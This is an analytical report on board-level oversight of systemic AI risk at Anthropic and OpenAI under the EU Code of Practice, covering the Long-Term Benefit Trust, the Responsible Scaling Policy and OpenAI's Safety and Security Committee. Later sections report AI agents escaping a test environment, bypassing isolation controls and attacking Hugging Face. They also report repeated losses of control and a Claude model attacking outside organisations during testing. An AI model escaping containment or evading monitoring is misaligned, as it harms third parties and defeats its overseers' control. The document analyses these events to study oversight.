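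Anthropic's other statements do not establish which legal entity is the provider. In its statement on the Code, Anthropic named the intended signatory only as "Anthropic". When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law, it said the document would also serve "other regulatory requirements", but did not name a European provider. Business Post's *Anthropic follows rival OpenAI with Irish operation* reported a spokesman's hope that Ireland would become the company's lead establishment in the EU, but this concerns the group's plans, not its status under the Act.

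Which entity is the provider matters for Anthropic because its best-known safeguards are at the parent company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the LTBT can elect a majority of the board of Anthropic, PBC. If that company is the provider, its board is the provider's management body. If Anthropic Ireland is the provider, Anthropic has the same problem as OpenAI, and a director employed in Dublin would probably also have a stake in the parent. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026) reports that Anthropic granted options and stock units through its Dublin operation.

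It is also uncertain which company is the provider of Gemini. Google Ireland Limited is one candidate, since it contracts with consumers in most of Europe under Google's terms of service and the Commission supervises it under the Digital Services Act for services such as YouTube. As with Claude.ai, that does not make it the provider of the model, and Google LLC, the main American operating company, is at least as plausible. Either way, the provider would be a subsidiary of Alphabet, so Google would have to explain how a committee of Alphabet's board can oversee risk on the provider's behalf.

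### Oversight at the subsidiary, the parent or both

Leaving oversight with the subsidiary alone keeps legal responsibility in one place. It works only if the subsidiary's board has a right to the evidence, some influence over decisions before release, and outside members who understand the risks. A group willing to provide all this could make the arrangement credible, but it would have to give a small European company a say in how the parent trains its models.

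Oversight at the parent solves most of the practical problems, because the parent's directors can question the executives who make the decisions and, in most groups, replace them. The Code leaves room for this, since its definition of a management body does not specify which company the body must belong to or which country's law applies. The basic duty also lets the signatory allocate responsibilities to suit its "governance structure", which can reasonably include its corporate group. Even if a parent's committee is not part of the provider's management body, it may count as a suitable independent body. The weakness is that the provider is responsible for the oversight but has no legal power to make its parent's directors carry it out.

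The best arrangement for most groups is to use both boards and put the division of work in writing. EU banking supervisors already expect something similar when a bank outsources work to its own parent: the two companies need a written agreement, and the bank's board remains responsible. For systemic risk, an agreement between the provider and its parent should cover at least the following points:

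- The parent's committee oversees how the group assesses and mitigates systemic risk, including during training and internal use.
- The provider's board receives the Model Report, the internal safety advice behind a release decision and the assurance findings in time to act on them. It hears about serious incidents quickly enough to meet the Code's reporting deadlines.
- The provider's board can put questions to the parent's committee and get a written answer, and it can delay a European release until it does.
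- The parent gives the provider enough staff and money to examine what it receives. The Code makes the management bodies responsible for overseeing resources, so the provider's directors should not delegate that task away completely.

OpenAI already does part of this, because under section 7.1 material updates go to both the SSC and the Irish board. But the published text does not divide the work between them or give the Irish directors a right to see evidence about particular models. Anthropic and Google would first have to state which company is the provider, because a delegation has to come from a named company.

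## Oversight at Anthropic: the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic's American parent company, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of the board, could each fill the Code's oversight role. The board has legal authority over the executives, but two of them sit on it. The LTBT is more independent, but its main power is to choose directors. Its say over particular models depends on a company policy that the board can change.

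### How the LTBT works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a shareholder in Anthropic with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh the public's interests, but members of the public cannot replace directors who neglect those interests. Anthropic therefore announced the trust in 2023 and gave it the right to elect part of the board. The trust has the same purpose as the company, "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

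The LTBT's right to elect and remove directors comes from Class T shares, which only it holds. The number of directors it could elect and remove grew in steps, as time passed and as Anthropic raised money, and the terms guaranteed it a majority of the board within four years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a reverse split on 17 September 2026 turned the LTBT's holding into a single share. That share has no economic value, no expiry date and no vote on other shareholder matters.

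Anthropic must notify the LTBT before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The notice requirement does not let the trustees veto these actions, so if they object, they have to act through the directors they elected.

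Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms. According to Anthropic's July announcement of a new trustee (Anthropic, 2026), trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. A trustee who angers the executives or a large investor is therefore protected from both, although the other trustees could decline to renew that trustee's term.

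In late October 2026, the LTBT had four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology, joined in October.

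The empty seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A waiting period between the two posts would remove the suspicion that trustees go easy on the company in the hope of a job, though one such move does not show that they do. The LTBT also lost some expertise when he left, because he had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, as Anthropic noted when he became a trustee.

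The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are supposed to have expertise. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems safe. None of the four current trustees is an AI safety researcher. They are well qualified to question how the company makes decisions, but they will depend on others to tell them when a safety test is misleading.

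### The board and the majority of April 2026

Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats. According to loops, common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred shareholders, mostly investors from earlier funding rounds, elected Yasmin Razavi. The LTBT had the right to elect the other four directors.

The LTBT filled its fourth board seat on 14 April 2026 with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Jay Kreps, a software executive. Anthropic announced that LTBT appointees now held a majority of the board, four of seven seats, at least a year before the deadline it had set in 2023.

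The majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the LTBT had not replaced him by 7 October, when loops published the count. That left three LTBT appointees among six directors, so for more than four months the LTBT did not have the majority it was entitled to. The certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive, whom the LTBT had not elected, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The prospectus describes the LTBT's appointees as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which counts vacant seats too, but the number of sitting directors matters more for the Code's purposes.

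The listing then changed who elects the rest of the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company announced the closing of the offering the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Under the prospectus, a company owned by the seven co-founders receives one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the LTBT does not choose. Investors therefore no longer control a seat. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

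Between them, then, the LTBT and the founders pick the whole board. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, also chairs it.

### Is there a committee for systemic risk?

Anthropic almost certainly has at least one board committee of the type the presumption requires. The company counts as "controlled" under Nasdaq's rules because the founders hold more than half of the general votes. Controlled companies don't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations, but they must have an audit committee. A newly listed company has up to a year to fill that committee entirely with independent directors.

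An audit committee's required work concerns accounts and auditors, so it would satisfy the presumption only if its charter or Anthropic's Framework also made it responsible for overseeing systemic risk. It is uncertain whether any committee of Anthropic's board has that responsibility. Anthropic's main safety policy assigns tasks to "the Board" and never mentions a committee. The places to check are the "Management" section of the prospectus and the committees' charters.

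### Who can overrule the LTBT

Anthropic called the LTBT an experiment and designed ways to change it. It expected most changes to come by agreement, either between the trustees and the board or between the trustees and the other shareholders. But "failsafe" provisions let shareholders change the LTBT and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The required supermajority rises as the LTBT's powers grow. Anthropic did not give the percentages in its 2023 announcement.

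Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), writing as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe the trust's design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of shareholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Somebody needs this power because a trust for a general purpose has no beneficiaries who could complain if the trustees neglected it. The arrangement is still awkward, because Anthropic can take action against the trustees who are supposed to check it.

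The certificate of incorporation that loops examined contained no override. It allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary shares only with the LTBT's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. The failsafe must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Neither was a "Voting Agreement" that the LTBT appears to have signed, which might limit whom it can appoint. Companies that go public must file their important contracts with the US securities regulator, so the exhibits to the prospectus may now answer some of these questions.

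The prospectus suggests that the power to overrule the LTBT now belongs mainly to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can do so. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, a separate class that has no economic value and carries votes on only a few matters. Outside investors have little say because public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general votes, and Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry none.

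This affects whether the LTBT counts as a "suitable independent body" under the Code. The strict reading requires independence from investors, and the LTBT has more of that than almost any board in the industry. The lenient reading requires independence only from the executives. The founders' role is a problem here because they include the chief executive and the president, and they would need the votes of employees who work for them.

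The LTBT should still qualify under the Code. An override needs the support of a large group of people, who might side with the trustees, and it would attract a lot of attention. An ordinary board committee, which clearly qualifies, has much less protection, because the full board can usually dissolve it by simple majority.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy gives each body

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, gives the LTBT its role in decisions about particular models. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy also creates a staff post, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), to carry it out.

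A Risk Report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and usually trusted outsiders do too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO approve the report. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the development or release plans that depend on it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the LTBT.

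Normally, the board and the Trust learn of a decision after the executives have made it. Both must approve the report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger, given the risks that other companies' models unavoidably pose. For example, Anthropic might judge a model dangerous in absolute terms but release it because rivals already offer something similar.

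Requiring approval here makes sense, because a company under commercial pressure will find this argument very tempting. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a "major" role, and it makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls on interpretation. The RSO, who would otherwise need approval from the board and the LTBT, may therefore be able to decide that the role is not "major" and that no approval is needed.

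Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, did not change this sequence or the powers that the LTBT had gained in version 3.2 on 29 April. Anthropic (2026) lists those powers in its log of changes. The LTBT can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, which Anthropic must then arrange. Anthropic must consult the board about its choice of reviewers, but it needs the LTBT's approval. It must also brief the LTBT regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

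External review partly makes up for the trustees' lack of technical background by giving them a source of information besides the executives. The reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything in the report, since Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They may also publish criticism, as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

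The timing of the external review is weaker, because the reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, when a model may already be in use. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks for comments within 30 days. It intends to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the LTBT consider a report, but has not committed to this.

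Risk Reports also do not accompany each new model. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than its predecessors, it publishes a separate analysis, but the four steps apply only to Risk Reports. The briefings may give the trustees earlier warning, depending on how often they take place, which the policy does not specify.

The board gets some information that the LTBT does not. Anthropic updates the directors every quarter on staff reports that the company may have broken the policy, and tells them promptly if it confirms a breach with a material safety risk. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, staff can send it to a director. The policy contains no equivalent rules for the LTBT. It also does not require Anthropic to tell either body about an incident just because it is serious, such as the one in which a Claude model attacked three outside organisations during testing.

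The LTBT's powers under the policy are also less secure than its right to elect directors. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board must consult the LTBT but can approve them without its consent. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One strengthened the LTBT, and a later version could reverse that. Directors the LTBT elected would probably resist such a change, but this protection depends on the LTBT keeping its seats filled.

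### The Frontier Compliance Framework

The Responsible Scaling Policy is probably not the most important document under the Code. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and deliberately incomplete, and uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond it. The main one is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for the Californian law.

Anthropic appears to have adapted this framework to the Code. When Anthropic first described it in December 2025, it listed three risks, namely cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage and loss of control. In the July 2026 update of its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic (2026) added harmful manipulation. The Code requires every signatory to assess these four risks, whereas the Californian law does not single out manipulation.

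The Responsible Scaling Policy covers a narrower range of risks than the Code. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. A Risk Report may discuss cyberattacks or manipulation, but the policy does not require it to. The trustees could therefore receive every document due to them under the policy and still learn little about these two of the Code's four risks.

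Both of Anthropic's descriptions of the compliance framework cover its system for testing models, its safeguards, protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and incident response. Neither names an overseer, so the framework's own governance provisions are the first thing to check. If they name only the board, the LTBT's powers under the Responsible Scaling Policy are a useful addition, but Anthropic cannot rely on the LTBT to qualify for the presumption. If they name neither body, Anthropic also has a problem meeting the basic duty, unless another document it gives the AI Office names an overseer.

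### Is the LTBT too weak?

Critics of the LTBT complain about its secrecy, its limited powers and its choice of trustees. loops argues that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable models, and that Anthropic should publish the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep running Anthropic largely as they wish, and thinks the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a passage in the prospectus according to which the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

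Formal power has also failed in a crisis before. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker cites the episode in asking who at Anthropic could really refuse when profit and safety conflict. The LTBT has less direct power over executives than OpenAI's board had, because it would first have to persuade its directors to act or replace them with others who would.

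The LTBT's defenders can point to the changes made in 2026. The LTBT now has the right to elect a majority of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. It can have outsiders check the company's account of its own risks, and it has a vote when Anthropic relies on its competitors' behaviour. Public shareholders cannot outvote it. The founders' share will eventually expire but the LTBT's will not, so its relative influence should grow as founders leave.

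The critics have the stronger argument about a crisis, because outsiders cannot judge how the LTBT would fare in a conflict with the founders without knowing the override thresholds and what the Voting Agreement requires. But the Code mostly covers routine supervision, for which the LTBT is better equipped than it was when Anthropic created it. The passage that Popular AI cites is a weak objection here, because strategy and daily management are executive functions under the Code.

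Mowshowitz's complaint about the trustees is more serious under the Code because it bears on whether the LTBT is suitable and has the access to knowledge that Measure 8.2 requires. Four trustees with careers in other fields could meet that standard if they had expert staff or frequent external reviews. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives them the right to ask for reviews, but no staff or budget of their own. Adding a trustee with experience in testing AI models would help a good deal, and the LTBT has an empty seat.

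### How the two bodies fare against the Code

The table applies the checklist to the LTBT and to the full board, on the assumption that Anthropic's American parent is the provider.

| Point | LTBT | Full board |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | To ensure that Anthropic balances shareholders' interests with its public benefit purpose; the safety policy adds specific powers | General authority over the company; the safety policy adds specific tasks |
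| Membership | Could qualify as an independent body | Directors, but the presumption asks for a specific committee |
| Independence | Strong towards investors; founders and employees together can reportedly overrule it | The LTBT is entitled to elect the majority, but the chief executive and the president are members |
| Information | Risk Reports, briefings, external reviews on request | Risk Reports, updates on possible breaches of the policy |
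| Resources | No staff or budget under the safety policy | Can direct the company to provide staff and advisers |
| Power to act | Elects and removes directors; must approve a Risk Report in one case | Can overrule or dismiss the executives |
| Written record | Receives decisions and reports; the policy does not require a record of its advice | Approves changes to the policy; the policy does not require a record of its questions on Risk Reports |

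The LTBT is independent enough but lacks the required mandate. The presumption requires Anthropic to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk to a particular body, and the right to elect directors and request reviews does not amount to that responsibility. Anthropic also stated in its 2023 announcement of the structure that the company "will continue to be overseen by its board", which suggests that the role belongs to the board. The LTBT would have a good claim to it if the compliance framework explicitly gave it the role and extended its briefings and its right to external review to all four of the Code's risks.

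The board has the opposite problem, because its authority is clear but its independence is open to question. The chief executive and the RSO can decide first without breaching the Code, which gives overseers no vote on individual models. But the chief executive approves a Risk Report and then sits on the board that is supposed to oversee how he did it. Anthropic could argue that a board with a majority of LTBT appointees is itself a suitable independent body. Its case is better than OpenAI's for its Irish board, because people without a stake in the company choose most of Anthropic's directors. The presumption's wording on committees still counts against this argument. The argument was also much weaker while Kreps's seat was empty.

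Without a committee, Anthropic would probably have to rely on the basic duty. It has good grounds to argue that its allocation suits its structure, because its board has real power, investors cannot control the second body, and both bodies regularly receive risk assessments. But the published documents do not plainly state which body oversees systemic risk or what the other one is for.

Anthropic could qualify for the presumption on oversight most simply by forming a committee of outside directors whom the LTBT has elected. The chief executive would then be absent when directors examine his decisions, and Anthropic would not have to change the LTBT. Narasimhan would be an obvious member, since he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry.

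## Oversight at OpenAI: the Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee

For EU purposes, OpenAI has assigned oversight of systemic risk to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. But the strongest safety body in the group is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can stop the release of a model. Two American attorneys general secured the SSC's powers in agreements with OpenAI in October 2025. Nine months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and it is still unclear what the SSC knew beforehand.

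### The Foundation and the company it controls

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. It then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC ("the PBC"), a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation.

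The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors as long as the Foundation holds these shares. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe this power as "sole", so other shareholders may have a say. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that can vote on directors.

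Unlike Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the Foundation has a large financial stake in the company it controls. It held 26% of the PBC when the restructuring closed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, estimates that the stake was worth at least $190 billion at the March 2026 valuation. The Foundation's wealth is for charity, but delaying a model could still reduce the amount it can give away.

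Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so when the Foundation's board reviews the PBC's board, most of its members are reviewing themselves. The nine include Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

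*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the SSC had four members in November 2025, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, its members besides the chair and Nakasone were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Altman left the committee that year. With Christiano, it should now have five members, if nobody has left since November 2025.

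### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Delaware and California had leverage over OpenAI because state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's agreement is a contract that neither party can end alone, and a San Francisco court resolves disputes about it. OpenAI's safety commitments therefore have an outside enforcer, while those of an ordinary public benefit corporation do not.

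The most important promise is that, on safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to SSC members. It is stricter than the balancing of interests that Delaware law normally requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) singled out this promise when it called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, though it still described the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

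The rule excludes profit as a reason but leaves directors wide discretion, because the mission is broad enough that a director could honestly believe releasing a model quickly serves it. As of September 2026, OpenAI had also not said publicly which issues it counts as "safety and security".

The SSC has authority to oversee OpenAI's safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". It can require measures to reduce risk and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that would give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. California was to receive a copy, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the SSC must approve a dangerous experiment or only the release of a finished model.

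The table applies the checklist to the SSC's formal position.

| Point | The SSC on paper |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Covers development as well as release, and the agreement does not exclude any of the Code's four risks |
| Membership | A committee of directors, but they are directors of the Foundation and not of the company that OpenAI designates as the provider |
| Independence | The chair may not sit on the PBC's board; the other members may |
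| Information | The chair may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the safety information that its directors receive |
| Resources | The PBC must give the Foundation reasonable staff and services without charge; if they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides |
| Power to act | Can require changes or halt a release |
| Written record | The PBC must report publicly on its mission at least once a year; the agreement does not require a record of the SSC's own advice |

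The SSC has more power than the Code calls for, but its access to information is weaker than it looks. The chair's right covers what reaches the PBC's directors, so this clause does not entitle the chair to hear about a problem that executives do not tell the board about. The SSC can presumably use its general authority to ask questions, but it must first know there is something to ask about.

### Two requests for delay

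In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He answered under oath six months later in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk brought over its move towards a for-profit structure. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter testified that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many times for more information or data before its final review, and that this too had held up a model. He also said the company had not pushed back when the SSC used its authority.

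The testimony about delays is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than receive presentations. It also suggests that the SSC reviews models before release, whereas Anthropic's board and trust usually receive a Risk Report after executives have approved it.

However, Kolter's quoted answer leaves out which models were delayed, what the risks were and how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that the executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, while the agreement lets the SSC require them. This may just be polite wording, but the difference would matter if the executives ever refused.

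### The case against the SSC

The most detailed criticism is in Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report, written by staff of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The report accepts that OpenAI has kept the promise about halting releases. Its main complaint is that the SSC may be unable to use its powers well.

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Kolter was also running a university department when O'Brien interviewed him. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, five months after the restructuring, and the hires it announced work on grants and general operations. By September, no public evidence had been found that the Foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the PBC. It also had no chief executive then. Taylor testified in the Musk trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety"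 and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a co-author, had been more hopeful in 2025, when he told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff.

The evidence on staffing is thin because, under the agreement, PBC employees could be supporting the SSC without any public notice. That would help with the workload, but those employees would normally report to the executives whom the SSC oversees. The SSC would be better off with a few technical staff whom the Foundation hires and pays itself. The Foundation can afford them, since its stake is worth nearly $200 billion.

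The second complaint concerns the shared directors and their business interests. *Not For Private Gain* counts six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The six include D'Angelo, because Quora's chatbot service is a large OpenAI customer, but not Kolter or Nakasone. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year since the agreement, adds that D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. If D'Angelo is still on the SSC, his interests are a better reason to question its independence than the overlap between the boards.

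The overlap has some advantages. Directors who sit on both boards know the business, and they can get the PBC's board to carry out what the SSC decides. They also have to follow the mission-only rule on both boards when they deal with safety, so their conflict of interest is less serious there than it would be in, say, a dispute over money between the Foundation and the PBC. But this depends on directors ignoring profit when they make safety decisions, which nobody outside the boardroom can check.

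OpenAI's own safety documents also contain little about the SSC. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main policy on dangerous capabilities, was still the April 2025 version when the coalition published its report. That version predates the restructuring and does not reflect the SSC's power to require safety measures. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework mentions the SSC only as a recipient of updates. Its passage on approving a model refers to recommendations from the internal Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, but not to the SSC.

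It is also unclear how long the arrangement will last. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contractual rights will survive. Only the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, but most of its members also sit on the PBC's board. California would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to give up its sole right to appoint directors.

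### What did the SSC know before July 2026?

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the hardest test the SSC has faced. About 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

For judging the overseers, the preceding weeks matter more than the attack. Not For Private Gain reconstructs them from OpenAI's own reports, a conference talk and press coverage:

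- In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

OpenAI's staff therefore had several chances to stop. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC played any part in these decisions, or whether anyone had told it about earlier failures to contain models. OpenAI said in July that the SSC would oversee the investigation, but that concerns its role after the breach.

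Either the SSC did not know, in which case the fault lies mainly in how information reaches it, or it knew and let the tests continue, in which case its members misjudged the risk. The first explanation is likelier, because OpenAI's managers seem not to have understood the danger themselves and so could not have warned the committee. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

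That excuse does not apply to 27 June, when staff knew enough to consider stopping the test. A board committee cannot look at every security alert at a large company, but losing control of a model is one of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. A sensible reporting rule would require staff to tell the SSC promptly when a model gets around its containment, even if the engineers think they have fixed the problem.

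The SSC's power to halt a release, like the Irish board's power to refuse one, does not help when a model causes harm during testing. But the SSC's mandate includes development, so it could have examined the testing arrangements in advance. Whether it could have ordered a pause in the tests depends on the unpublished contract.

OpenAI's account concentrates on technical repairs. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises a report of 26 August in which OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also said that the incident had not affected customer data, product functionality or the availability of its services. Hugging Face found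 that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets on its platform.

California sued both the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack, and that it has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That is partly fair, since Anthropic has disclosed breaches of its own, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact.

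The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than on the 2025 agreement, so the court may never rule on whether the SSC did its job. The evidence could still be revealing, especially any record of how many of the 80 cases reached the SSC and how soon. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to provide full information about the incidents. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had promised the same office regular meetings and "timely information about its operations".

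### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He is also a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

Christiano's views make it hard to see his appointment as a reward for loyalty. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, stressing that these estimates are subjective. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He writes that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that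 outsiders should judge AI developers by verifiable behaviour and results. Kolter and Christiano give the SSC two members who can question a safety test on technical grounds, an advantage over Anthropic's current trustees.

A footnote to the announcement states that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" Christiano will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That is his title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body where he has worked on evaluating advanced models. The recusal almost certainly applies only to his government job, so that he does not help the government assess a company that he oversees. If it also applied to the SSC, he could do almost nothing there.

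Christiano's appointment also affects whether OpenAI has kept its promise to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware's version of the promise required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, counting the SSC's chair. His appointment clearly satisfies that version. It may not satisfy California's, which requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, an existing director would have had to give up a seat on the PBC's board, and none did.

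The looser reading is better because the clause is meant to increase the number of directors who have no duties to the PBC, and a newcomer serves that purpose as well as an existing director would. Christiano's observer seat does not prevent the appointment from counting either, since Kolter also has the right to observe the PBC's meetings. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, although it calls this "the bare minimum".

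Another change could make the SSC better informed. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If their findings go directly to the SSC, it will have a source of information besides the executives.

Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the PBC's first annual report on its mission to disclose how the SSC learned of safety incidents and what it did about them. None had come out by early September, and OpenAI appears not to have published one by early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. The agreement gives no date for the first report, but "at least annually" would normally mean by late October 2026.

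### Is the SSC a suitable independent body?

On the lenient reading, the SSC is independent enough for the Code, because Altman is not a member and none of the publicly named members works for OpenAI. The SSC may also qualify without being a "suitable independent body", because it is a committee of directors and the Code does not specify which company's directors must provide the oversight.

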